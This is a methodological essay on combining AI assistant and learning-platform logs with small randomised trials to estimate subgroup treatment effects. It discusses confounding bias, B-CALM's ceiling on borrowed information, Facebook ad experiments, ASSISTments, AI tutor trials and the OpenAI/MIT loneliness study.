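In *Bayesian fusion forests for heterogeneous treatment effects on survival*, Jacobs, van der Pas and van Wieringen (2026) write the observed difference as τ(x) + c(x), where τ is the treatment effect and c is the bias from confounding. They prove that observational data identify only the sum, however large the sample. An observed difference of 0.40 could be an effect of 0.40 without confounding, or an effect of 0.10 with confounding of 0.30. A trial can separate the two by identifying τ, but only if the effect is the same in the trial and the observational data.

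Suppose participants in a trial use an assistant for a few minutes a day, which raises their loneliness by 0.10. Logged users choose to chat for hours, which raises theirs by 0.25, and the difference in the logs is 0.40. The confounding is therefore 0.15, but subtracting the trial's effect from the difference in the logs puts it at 0.30. The corrected estimate of 0.10 is right for trial participants but 0.15 too low for logged users.

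Extending a trial to all users therefore requires the assumption of equal effects, but this assumption matters less for making the trial's own estimate more precise. That only requires the total gap between the sources to be simple enough to learn, whether it comes from confounding or from different effects. Jacobs and colleagues point out that analysts who want to extend the result must assume at least one of equal effects and no confounding.

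Jacobs and his co-authors combined an HIV trial, ACTG 175, with a cohort study that followed men who had AIDS or were at risk of it for more than 25 years. The trial alone was inconclusive, but the combined analysis found that combination therapy benefits nearly every patient. Their model assumes that confounding is the same for every patient unless there is evidence otherwise. As in the example with one constant, the estimated differences between patients can then come largely from the cohort, so the added certainty depends partly on this assumption.

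### Weighting a biased estimate against an unbiased one

Instead of correcting the logs' estimate, an analyst can average it with the trial's. Suppose the trial's estimate is unbiased with variance v, and the logs' estimate has bias b and almost no variance. If the logs get weight w, the mean squared error is

$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2v$$

This is smallest when w = v/(v + b²), which gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{b^2}$$

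So even a biased estimate is worth using if it is weighted correctly. The correct weight depends on b, which the analyst has to estimate from the difference between the two estimates. The variance of that difference is also v, so a trial too small to measure the effect is also too small to measure the bias.

Some methods try to adapt to the bias. Jacobs and colleagues describe one, an "elastic" estimator developed by Yang and others, which tests for confounding and discards the observational data if it detects any. Such a test has little power in small subgroups. In a subgroup of 100 people, the trial's standard error is 0.2, so a test at the 5% level detects a bias of 0.2 only 17% of the time. With that bias, an analyst who fully trusted the logs whenever the test detected no confounding would usually make an error twice the size of the average effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues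 found.

### B-CALM and the ceiling on borrowing

B-CALM, the Bayesian method that Asiaee and Pal proposed in July 2026, makes the analyst state in advance how large the bias might be. With treatment a coded as 0 or 1, the average outcome in the trial is μ + aτ, and in the observational data it is

$$\mu + a\tau + b_0 + a\,b_\Delta$$

All four quantities can vary with a person's characteristics. The baseline bias b₀ is the difference in outcomes between untreated people in the two sources. The comparative bias b_Δ is the difference between the effect in the observational data and the effect in the trial. The analyst gives each bias a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. A narrow prior around zero for the comparative bias pools the two sources' information about the effect almost completely, while a very wide one means the effect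 estimate comes from the trial alone.

For a single effect, this implies a simple limit on what the logs can add. Suppose the comparative bias has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_b. The logs' estimate then differs from the trial's effect by a sampling error with variance σ²/n and a bias with variance σ_b². A trial with n_eff people would have an error variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

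$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/n + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{n}{1 + n\sigma_b^2/\sigma^2}$$

As n grows, this approaches a limit of σ²/σ_b². With arms of equal size and an outcome variance of 1, σ² is 4. The table shows how many trial participants the logs are then equivalent to.

| People in the logs | σ_b = 0.05 | σ_b = 0.1 | σ_b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 615 | 286 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1,379 | 385 | 99 |
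| 1,000,000 | 1,597 | 400 | 100 |
| Ceiling | 1,600 | 400 | 100 |

If σ_b is 0.1, increasing the number of logged people from 10,000 to a million adds the equivalent of only 15 trial participants, whereas halving σ_b quadruples the ceiling on how many participants the logs can be worth. The ceiling is lower for trials that already adjust for good covariates. If the covariates leave 60% of the variance unexplained, σ² is 2.4, and with a σ_b of 0.1 the logs are worth at most 240 participants.

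Even so, 400 participants would be a lot for a subgroup. If the trial has 100 people under 26 and σ_b for that group is 0.1, borrowing the effect estimate reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.09. In the earlier example of a subgroup of 100, using logs to improve the baseline prediction reduced it only from 0.155 to 0.148.

Asiaee and Pal prove a similar limit for effects that vary between people. The logs' information about any combination of effects cannot exceed the prior precision of the bias in that combination. Suppose the bias has a part shared by young and old users, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a separate part for each group, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For the average effect over two equal groups, the logs provide at most as much information as 44 trial participants. The shared part cancels in the difference between the groups, so for that difference the logs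 can provide as much information as up to 3,200 participants. Logs may therefore be more useful for comparing subgroups than for estimating the average, but only if confounding is similar in both groups.

Uncertainty about how log covariates correspond to trial covariates lowers the ceiling further. If it adds an error with standard deviation σ_enc to the effect, the ceiling becomes σ²/(σ_b² + σ_enc²). When σ_b and σ_enc are both 0.1, the ceiling falls from 400 to 200.

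Asiaee and Pal suggest setting σ_b by finding a range that contains the bias with 95% probability, then dividing half its width by 1.96. A σ_b of 0.1 requires being 95% sure that the bias is between about −0.2 and 0.2, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. They recommend reporting results for several values of σ_b, because a wrong choice can have serious consequences. With 100 trial participants and a σ_b of 0.1, the logs get 80% of the weight. If the true bias is 0.3, the estimate is off by 0.24 on average, and a 95% interval of ±0.18 contains the true effect only about one time in twenty.

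### How B-CALM performed

Asiaee and Pal simulated trials of 250 and 500 people and observational data on 5,000. They averaged over six candidate values of σ_b instead of fixing one, giving more weight to those that better explained the discrepancy between the two sources. The table shows averages over 24 settings. "OSCAR/CALM" stands for R-OSCAR, MR-OSCAR and CALM together.

| Method | Error of subgroup effects | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width | Less accurate than the trial alone |
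|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-CALM | 0.206 | 93.9% | 0.74 | 2% of runs |
| OSCAR/CALM | 0.228 | 89.0% | 0.74 | 1% |
| Trial only | 0.318 | 90.2% | 1.02 | |
| Naive pooling | 0.305 | 58.1% | 0.30 | 29% |
| Observational data only | 0.193 | 67.7% | 0.35 | 19% |

Using only the observational data appears to be the most accurate method, but the researchers left it out of the settings with the strongest bias. The averages also make borrowing in general look better, because 14 of the 24 settings had no comparative bias. The next table shows the error for trials of 500 people as the average comparative bias increases. The outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1.

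| Average comparative bias | Trial only | OSCAR/CALM | B-CALM | Naive pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.276 | 0.201 | 0.167 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.199 | 0.239 | 0.636 |
| 1.0 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 1.226 |

B-CALM was the better choice only when the bias was small. At a bias of 0.2, it was already slightly less accurate than the methods that calibrate outcome predictions, except with 250 participants, where it was still more accurate. Its coverage was lowest, at about 86%, at a bias of 0.5. The averaging still put 91% of the weight on a σ_b of 0.2 there, because the trials were too small to rule that value out. At a bias of 1.0, that weight fell to 3%.

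A separate simulation confirmed the ceiling. 50,000 observational records added about as much information as 400 trial participants when σ_b was 0.1, and 105 when it was 0.2, close to the values the formula gives. The intervals from naive pooling kept shrinking as records were added, whatever the bias. In another test, removing the comparative bias from the model reduced coverage from 91.5% to 32.4% but raised the error only from 0.195 to 0.259. An analyst who checked only the accuracy of the estimates could easily miss the drop in coverage.

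The obesity trial could not test this part of the method because its records of untreated children contained no effect to borrow. Asiaee and Pal got the 9.4% narrower interval by assuming a standard deviation of 0.05 for the baseline bias, which they chose with a score that rewards narrow intervals. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the interval was almost as wide as it was without the records (0.336 compared with 0.337).

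### What Facebook's experiments show about the bias

Nobody knows how large the comparative bias is in AI logs. The best evidence on a comparable question comes from Facebook, which records a great deal about its users and runs randomised trials of advertisements. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 of these trials, with 500 million observations. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all the observational methods tested. The methods usually overestimated the effect but sometimes underestimated it considerably.

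Three things make people who see an advertisement differ from those who do not. People who are online more see more advertisements and also buy more online. Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond. Who sees an advertisement also depends on how much other advertisers bid for the same person. For some campaigns, removing the bias would have required unrecorded covariates with more explanatory power than all the recorded ones combined.

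In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments, which had a median size of 7.4 million users. Many experiments measured several outcomes, so there were 1,673 comparisons. In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a test group that could see the advertisement and a control group that could not. The trial estimate compares these two groups. The observational estimate leaves out the control group and compares people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who did not.

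They adjusted for more than 5,000 features recorded before exposure, including age, gender, number of friends, recent activity, thousands of interests, Facebook's predictions of how the user would respond, and up to a month of earlier purchases or other outcomes. One method matched people with a similar predicted probability of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, combined a model of who saw it with a model of the outcome, so small errors in either have little influence on the result.

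The table shows median lifts, where lift is the percentage increase in an outcome over what it would have been without the advertisement.

| Outcome | Lift in the trials | Lift by matching | Lift by double machine learning | Error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
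| Late, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

In the journal version, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) report similar errors of 115, 107 and 62 points. Double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the type of outcome, but in 16% to 21% it was no better than comparing the two groups without adjustment. Errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers and for outcomes that were rare without the advertisement.

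Gordon and colleagues attribute the failures more to the data than to the models. Facebook runs a separate auction each time it decides who sees an advertisement, and it typically does not keep all the information used. Adjusting for a user's general characteristics cannot fully account for these decisions.

### From advertising to assistants

We can roughly convert these errors into a ceiling. The median effects in the trials were 0.028, 0.013 and 0.004 standard deviations for early, middle and late outcomes. Multiplying them by the ratio of error to lift gives median errors of about 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, σ_b is the median error divided by 0.67.

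| Outcome | Error relative to the effect | Ceiling if the bias is as large in standard deviations | Ceiling if it is as large relative to an effect of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 times | 150 participants | 12 participants |
| Middle | 6 times | 340 participants | 6 participants |
| Late | 11 times | 1,100 participants | 1 participant |

Depending on how the bias carries over, a very large log could be worth more than a thousand trial participants or almost none. The last column seems to understate the log's value, because we have no strong reason to expect confounding to be proportional to the effect. But the higher figures probably overstate its value for loneliness. Advertising outcomes are rare, so even a large relative error is small in standard deviations. If 1% of people would view a page anyway, an estimate that wrongly doubles this figure is off by only 0.1 standard deviations.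 Loneliness varies much more between people, so users and non-users could easily differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

Other differences between the two settings could make the bias larger or smaller for assistant logs than for advertising. Facebook's comparisons used the same outcome, period and population for both estimates, so the errors come almost entirely from who saw the advertisement. Combining assistant logs with an outside trial would add differences in measurement and in how people use the assistant. People also decide when to open an assistant, often for reasons that no company records, such as a bad day. But a company that surveyed its users before they chose between two versions could adjust for their earlier loneliness, which strongly predicts later loneliness. If the company decides which model answers a query, it could also store the information behind each decision,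 as Gordon and his co-authors recommend for advertising auctions.

The Facebook studies also compared average effects for whole campaigns, not differences between subgroups, so they don't show whether the bias is similar for different kinds of user. That matters most for estimating subgroup effects.

A company that has run many trials of its assistant could measure the bias directly. For each trial, it would estimate the effect from its logs and subtract the trial's estimate. The variance of these differences, minus the part due to sampling error, estimates σ_b², and repeating this for each subgroup would show how much the bias varies between them. With 20 large trials, the standard error of the estimated σ_b would be about 16% of its value if the biases are roughly normal. The result would apply to a new trial only if its treatment and outcome resemble those of the earlier ones. For example,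 20 trials of how a feature affects the number of messages sent would be little help in estimating the bias for effects on loneliness.

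## Learning platforms: student logs, small experiments and AI tutors

The closest tested case to combining assistant logs with a small trial comes from ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics. Outside researchers can run A/B tests on it that randomly assign each student one of two versions of an assignment, for example one with text hints or one with video hints. One typical test had 294 students, and its estimate of the effect on finishing the homework had a standard error of about four percentage points, too large to show whether the change helped or did harm. But the platform also holds logs on hundreds of thousands of students who were not in any test. *Precise unbiased estimation in randomized experiments using auxiliary observational data* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Sales and colleagues, 2023) used such logs to make 33 of these tests more precise.

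### How the estimator works

The outcome is whether a student completes a "skill builder", an assignment that normally ends once the student answers three problems in a row correctly.

1. The researchers train a neural network on the logs of 141,039 students outside the tests. From a student's record on up to ten earlier assignments, it predicts whether the student will complete the next one.
2. They apply the network to the earlier records of each participant i, which gives a prediction r_i between 0 and 1.
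3. They set participant i aside and fit a line, a + b·r, to the outcomes of the remaining participants, separately in each arm. The two lines give i's predicted outcome under each version.
4. They combine these two predictions into a baseline prediction m_i, using the same swapped weights as R-OSCAR. They then average the participants' pseudo-outcomes.

As before, a bad prediction adds noise but no bias, because step 3 keeps a participant's own outcome out of m_i. Unlike R-OSCAR, this estimator does not build on an effect learned from the logs, so confounding in the logs cannot bias the estimate. The network makes one prediction per student, whichever version the student gets, so the logs don't need to cover both arms.

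Fitting the slope b in step 3 also protects precision. A simpler estimator fixes b at 1 by subtracting r_i from each outcome. It was more precise than a plain difference in means in 27 of the 33 tests, but in one test the network predicted so badly that subtracting its predictions was equivalent to losing about 45% of the students. When the slope is fitted, a useless prediction gets a slope near zero and has little effect on the estimate, and a consistently wrong prediction can still improve precision because its slope is negative. None of the 33 estimates with fitted slopes was noticeably less precise than the difference in means.

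This estimator gives one average effect, whereas the methods for subgroup effects regress the pseudo-outcomes on covariates to estimate an effect for every profile. An analyst can estimate a subgroup's effect with this estimator by repeating steps 3 and 4 on members of that subgroup only. This requires no assumption about how the effect varies, but each estimate then uses only the few participants in that subgroup.

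### How much precision the logs added

Sales, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2023), in *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They compared 227 pairs of versions from 68 tests, which included 38,035 students, and trained their networks on 193,218 other students. The table gives the gains as the increase in sample size that would have reduced the variance by the same amount.

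| Comparison | Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 33 tests | Sales and colleagues, 227 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and trial covariates, against a difference in means | over 10% in 28 tests, over 25% in 15 | median about 20%, at most about 80% |
| Logs and trial covariates, against trial covariates alone | over 10% in 6 tests, a loss in 2 | about 10–20% in roughly half, close to 30% in a handful |

The second row shows what the logs contributed. In most of the 33 tests, the gain was equivalent to increasing the sample size by less than 10%, and a 10% increase narrows an interval by only 5%. The largest gain, over 65%, came from a test with 26 students, which is too few to estimate a variance reliably.

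The network's accuracy explains the typical gain. In the larger study, its predictions accounted for 18.4% of the variance in completion. Removing that variance improves precision as much as multiplying the sample size by 1/(1 − 0.184), or about 1.23, which is close to the median gain over a difference in means.

Sales and colleagues also trained separate networks on different parts of the logs. Records of earlier assignments explained 16.1% of the variance in the outcome and overall averages of past performance 14.3%, but daily counts of actions, such as answering a problem or asking for help, explained only 4.5%. The most predictive log data were therefore earlier measurements of something very similar to the outcome. Assistant logs contain plenty of daily activity but usually no earlier test or loneliness scores, so they may predict later scores much less well.

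Adjusting for baseline trial covariates alone can make estimates considerably more precise. In two further experiments on the platform, reported in *E-TRIALS* (Siedahmed, Pei and colleagues, 2025), this adjustment gave more precise estimates than a t-test.

### What happened in subgroups

Sales and colleagues formed subgroups of students with low or high values on nine measures of past work, such as the share of problems answered correctly, and on the network's prediction. They estimated 4,318 subgroup effects. Compared with using trial covariates alone, adding the logs improved precision by the equivalent of at least 10% more students in over half of the cases and at least 18% more in a quarter. In about 13% of cases, adding them made the estimate less precise.

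Suppose a subgroup has 100 students, 80% of whom complete the assignment. A difference in means then has a 95% margin of error of about ±16 percentage points, and increasing the sample size by 10% reduces it to about ±15.

Some gains and losses were much larger, including one gain equivalent to having five times as many students. But when the researchers adjusted only for the network's prediction, every loss of more than 10% against a difference in means, and all but one of the gains above a factor of 2.5, occurred in subgroups of fewer than 80 students. The average gain hardly changed with subgroup size. Many of the extreme results therefore probably reflect noise in the estimated variances.

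After a standard correction for the number of tests, adding the logs to the trial covariates increased the number of significant subgroup effects only slightly, from 23 to 25. The difference in means gave none. Under a stricter correction, adding the logs increased the number from 2 to 8.

Logs also help less when a subgroup is defined by the same information that the predictions rely on. Among students with a high predicted chance of completion, adjusting for the prediction was no better than a difference in means, because the predictions hardly varied within that group. A loneliness trial could have the same problem if it estimates effects for very lonely people and bases its predictions mostly on earlier loneliness.

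The log users did not have to resemble the participants closely. When Sales and colleagues retrained the network only on students whose first names suggested they were male, the gains were at least as large for everyone else as for those students.

### Why it was possible on this platform

ASSISTments recorded the same features and the same outcome for participants and non-participants. The network therefore needed only shared covariates (Z), and the researchers had nothing to impute. The outcome was also in the logs, so nobody had to survey or test the non-participants. For 22 of the 33 tests, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues could not match the assignment to earlier work in the logs, so they predicted completion of assignments in general and used the fitted slopes to adapt this prediction to each test.

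Students in both arms had used the platform before the test, and the network took only this earlier work as input. Logs collected during an experiment cannot go into the baseline prediction, because the treatment may have changed them.

The platform randomised students individually. As of 2023, the estimator did not cover experiments that randomise whole classes, as many school trials do.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

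The Tennessee trial comes closest to meeting these conditions among the 2026 AI tutor trials considered here. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools over two school years. The trial randomly assigned grades within each school either to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial mathematics sessions or to continue with their usual mix of teaching and software. The programme raised scores by 0.040 standard deviations per term, with a standard error of 0.019. The table shows how the effect differed between students.

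| Comparison | Difference in effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Black students and others | −0.008 | 0.022 |
| Hispanic students and others | −0.004 | 0.021 |
| Students eligible for free or cheaper meals and others | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Special-education students and others | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Grade 7 and grade 6 | 0.005 | 0.054 |
| Grade 8 and grade 6 | 0.087 | 0.074 |
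| Each additional standard deviation in the earlier score | 0.013 | 0.040 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the average effect is so small that the trial cannot rule out important differences. For example, the estimates are 0.029 for boys and 0.050 for girls, but the true effect for girls could easily be twice the effect for boys, or no larger.

The first five standard errors are nevertheless smaller than the formula for individually randomised trials would suggest. Under that formula, the standard error of a difference between two equal subgroups is twice that of the average effect, but here the two are almost the same. This is probably because Oreopoulos and Low randomised whole grades. A better teacher in one grade adds noise to the estimate of the average effect, but this noise mostly cancels in comparisons of girls and boys in the same grade. It doesn't cancel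 in comparisons between grades, which have much larger standard errors.

The baseline covariates included an earlier mathematics score, gender, race and eligibility for cheaper meals. Including the earlier score reduced the standard error of the average effect from 0.046 to 0.019, as much as having almost six times as many grades would. Adding demographics reduced it only to 0.018. To reduce it further, logs would have to improve on a prediction that is already good.

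The platform's logs cannot do this. Oreopoulos and Low had weekly minutes, skills practised and numbers of chats for treated students, and individual messages for 563 of them in the second year. Control students hardly used the platform, so the logs in effect cover only the treated arm, and they mostly record what students did after assignment. Minutes of practice would therefore indicate which arm a student was in, and a model that used them to predict scores could bias the estimate.

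The district's own records are more suitable. All its students, including those who never needed remedial sessions, take the same mathematics test three times a year. An analyst could train a model on non-participants to predict outcomes from earlier scores and demographics, then calibrate it to the trial. This is calibrated borrowing with school records in place of assistant logs, and it appears feasible.

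It would probably add little, though. The trial has 6,902 observations, each for one student in one term, and only about a dozen covariates, so the trial data alone are enough to estimate the outcome regression well. The district would need to add richer information from before the trial, such as attendance, answers to individual test questions or several years of scores. It switched to the current test only in autumn 2024, so it does not yet have a long series of comparable scores.

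### Comparing the trial with an observational estimate

The Tennessee trial also allows a rare check on taking the effect from observational data. Oreopoulos and Low compare their result with an observational study by Eames and colleagues (2026), which used differences in practice between classrooms to estimate the effect of Khan Academy, without the AI tutor, on the same test. The study estimated a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, while the trial implies 0.0072, with a standard error of 0.0040.

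At about 8.6 hours of practice a year, the amount in the trial, these figures correspond to yearly gains of 0.040 and 0.062. The observational estimate is 0.022 lower, but because of the trial's sampling error, the comparative bias could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.05. The agreement is encouraging compared with the advertising studies, where observational estimates were often several times too high, but a bias as large as the effect itself would also fit these data.

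The two studies tested different products, but this may matter less than it seems because students seldom used the tutor. The median student sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to structured practice.

The comparison provides even less information about subgroups. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less per hour. The trial's estimate of how the effect varies with earlier scores is in the same direction, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.09 per standard deviation. With an interval that wide, an analyst who used the observational pattern to estimate subgroup effects would be relying on it almost entirely.

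Simple associations in the logs would not adequately replace a careful observational design. Among treated students, each additional weekly chat with Khanmigo was associated with a score 0.006 standard deviations higher, but the association disappeared when Oreopoulos and Low controlled for the number of skills a student had mastered.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger effect, with scores rising by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029). Teachers were asked to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classes, from 12 schools according to Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

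The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.12, as large as in an unadjusted trial that randomised only 290 students individually. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 24 treated and 24 control clusters and 1,637 students at the final test. With J classes of m students, the variance of the average effect is roughly

$$\frac{4}{J}\left(\sigma_{\text{class}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{student}}^2}{m}\right)$$

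where the two variances describe differences between classes and between students in the same class. If the total variance in scores is 1, a standard error of 0.12 means that differences between classes account for about 14% of it. Because each class has about 34 students, individual differences largely average out, and about 85% of the variance of the estimated effect comes from the classes. Even a perfect prediction of how students compare with their classmates would narrow the interval for the average effect by only 8%.

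Student logs could be more useful for comparing effects on stronger and weaker students, since differences between classes mostly cancel in that comparison. Under the same assumptions, the difference in effect between two halves of each class has a standard error of about 0.09, smaller than that of the average effect. Nearly all of this error comes from variation among individual students, whose outcomes logs might help to predict. Without logs, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26, which is as large as the average effect. Adjusting for earlier scores should allow it to detect smaller differences.

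Google has conversations from the trial, but they took place after assignment, so they can show how students used the tutor but cannot provide a baseline covariate. According to a post on Google's Africa blog, students sought conceptual understanding in over 90% of them. Gemini's many other users presumably did not take the trial's mathematics test, so their logs cannot be used to learn to predict scores on it. The researchers could use calibrated borrowing if they gave the same test to students in other schools and collected the same information about them beforehand. For the average effect, they would need information that predicts differences between classes, such as a class's earlier results.

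### Tutors designed by university instructors

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors improved learning. In such a trial, course results from earlier years could help explain differences between classes that student logs do not. Universities typically already have these results for students who never joined a trial.

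Borrowing across courses would be harder, because the instructors built different tools. In 25 classes, the AI explained course material or answered questions about deadlines and policies. In 19, it coached students without giving away answers, and in 18 it helped them practise for exams. A long conversation could reflect careful reasoning in one course and a search for the syllabus in another, so a model trained on one tool's logs might predict poorly for users of another. Results from earlier years of the same course are a better source, and could improve the baseline prediction for students without the tutor if the exam has stayed comparable.

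## Loneliness and dependence: ChatGPT's platform study and its 981-person trial

An assistant's logs contain no loneliness scores, whereas schools hold test scores even for students who never join a trial. This makes logs harder to combine with a trial, as the joint work that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025 shows. The researchers analysed conversations on ChatGPT's platform, surveyed users and ran a four-week trial. They applied the same family of automatic classifiers to conversations from the platform and the trial.

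### The trial and its results

Fang and colleagues gave each participant a new ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, each combining one of three modes with one of three conversation types.

| | Version | What participants got |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Text | ChatGPT without its Advanced Voice Mode |
| | Neutral voice | A voice with instructions to be formal and efficient |
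| | Engaging voice | A voice with instructions to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions |
| Conversation type | Personal | A daily prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory |
| | Non-personal | A daily prompt, such as learning to budget |
| | Open-ended | No prompt |

The 981 people who completed the trial produced more than 300,000 messages. Each condition had 109 people on average, and the smallest had 99. Questionnaires measured loneliness (scored 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5), which covers signs of addiction such as preoccupation and withdrawal.

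The reported effects of the conditions changed between versions of the work. Phang and colleagues summarised an analysis that adjusted for age, gender and time spent with ChatGPT. Both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group, and had less problematic use. The group assigned personal conversations ended up lonelier than the group assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent. A revised version of the trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effects of the conditions on any of the four outcomes. The adjustment for time spent may explain part of the change, because it can make a condition appear to have an effect when it has none, as an example below shows.

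Both versions report that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in socialising, which means time spent accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in these changes. With 981 people, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to −0.16.

On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the trial than at the start. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether these changes would have happened without it. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 trial, in which people gave up AI, addresses that question.

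Dropout could also bias the results, because groups that were alike at assignment can become different as people leave. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and only 39% completed the study. To count as completing it, participants had to fill in the main surveys, never miss the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and have at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. If lonely people found text dull and quit, but found voice engaging and stayed, those who finished in the voice group would be lonelier even if voice had no effect. The nine conditions ended up similar in size, which suggests that similar numbers left each one, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of people left.

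### How precisely the trial can measure one subgroup

Suppose a quarter of participants are under 30, and an analyst wants to estimate how the engaging voice affects their loneliness compared with text. Pooling the three conversation types gives 327 people per mode, of whom 82 are under 30. The standard error of the effect in this subgroup is √(2/82), or 0.156 standard deviations.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start makes the estimate much more precise. The starting score had a coefficient of 0.88, so if scores varied equally at the start and end, it explains about 77% of the variance in final scores. Under that assumption, the adjustment reduces the standard error to 0.475 times its unadjusted value. The table shows the results in standard deviations.

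| Engaging voice compared with text | People per mode | 95% margin, unadjusted | 95% margin, adjusted | Detectable with 80% power, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 327 | ±0.15 | ±0.07 | 0.10 |
| Under 30 | 82 | ±0.31 | ±0.15 | 0.21 |
| Under 30, open-ended conversations only | 27 | ±0.53 | ±0.25 | 0.36 |
| Difference between under-30s and everyone else | 82 and 245 | ±0.35 | ±0.17 | 0.24 |

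The trial can therefore detect fairly small average effects, but not small differences between subgroups. The logs would probably add little precision. If they predicted a tenth of the variance that remains after adjustment, the margin of error for people under 30 would fall from ±0.145 to ±0.138.

### The platform study

For the platform study, Phang and colleagues concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT in real time. They followed a control group, sampled at random from people who used this mode, and a group of power users. People joined the power users if they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice messages on at least one day of the study, and they stayed in the group from then on. This rule selects people when their use is at a peak, so their use would tend to fall afterwards even if nothing about them changed.

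Each classifier is a prompt that has a language model answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. Twenty narrower ones check, for example, whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant uses a pet name. To save computation, the researchers ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had come back positive. Even so, the platform study needed about 36 million classifications.

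Emotional use was very concentrated. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the typical person rarely or never triggered most classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. This makes it hard to study harm to the most emotionally involved users in a trial. If one person in a hundred is at risk, 981 participants would include about ten, or about three per mode.

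The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website in November 2024. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Its eleven questions included whether people considered ChatGPT a friend and whether using it had changed their desire to interact with others, but the survey did not include a loneliness scale. The respondents were volunteers, and the pop-up did not reach people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, where Advanced Voice Mode was first available.

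Only about 400 users had both survey answers and labelled conversations mostly in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. The labels therefore contain some information about how people feel, but comparing them with a loneliness questionnaire would provide stronger evidence.

### What the two sources have in common

| Role | In the trial | In the platform study |
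|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Mode and conversation type, set by chance | Mode and topics, chosen by the user |
| Outcome | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | None of these scales |
| Shared covariates (Z) | Age | Age, if OpenAI linked its account records |
| Trial-only covariates (U) | Gender, relationship status, earlier chatbot use, loneliness and socialising at the start | |
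| Log-only covariates (V) | | Earlier messages, share of voice use, labels on earlier conversations, survey answers |
| Recorded after assignment | Time spent, topics, labels on conversations | No assignment took place |

Age is the only clear candidate for Z, but it was not available in the platform study as run. To protect privacy, the researchers did not link the survey answers and labels to any other information about the user.

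Both sources have conversation labels, but these can't serve as a second shared covariate. Trial participants had new accounts, so all their labelled conversations took place after assignment. The trial's only information about earlier use came from a questionnaire.

### Where the calibration stops

An analyst who tried to run MR-OSCAR on these data, to compare the engaging voice with text, would get the following results.

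1. **Fitting a model that predicts V from Z.** With age as the only shared covariate, the imputed history of conversations depends on age alone and adds almost nothing.
2. **Fitting an outcome model to the logs for each condition.** This step fails because the logs contain no loneliness scores. A survey could have supplied them for up to 4,076 people, but only about 400 would also have had labels, hardly more than the 327 people in each mode of the trial. The conditions do not match either. The public could not use the engaging or the neutral voice, and the researchers labelled only voice conversations for the users they followed. At best, ordinary voice use could stand in for the engaging voice, while the model for text would have to come from the trial alone.
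3. **Correcting the predictions with trial outcomes.** The trial has enough data for this, but the correction would have to learn the role of the best predictor, loneliness at the start, entirely from the trial.
4. **Computing pseudo-outcomes and regressing them on the trial's covariates.** This works without the logs, in which case it is just RACER, the trial-only estimator.

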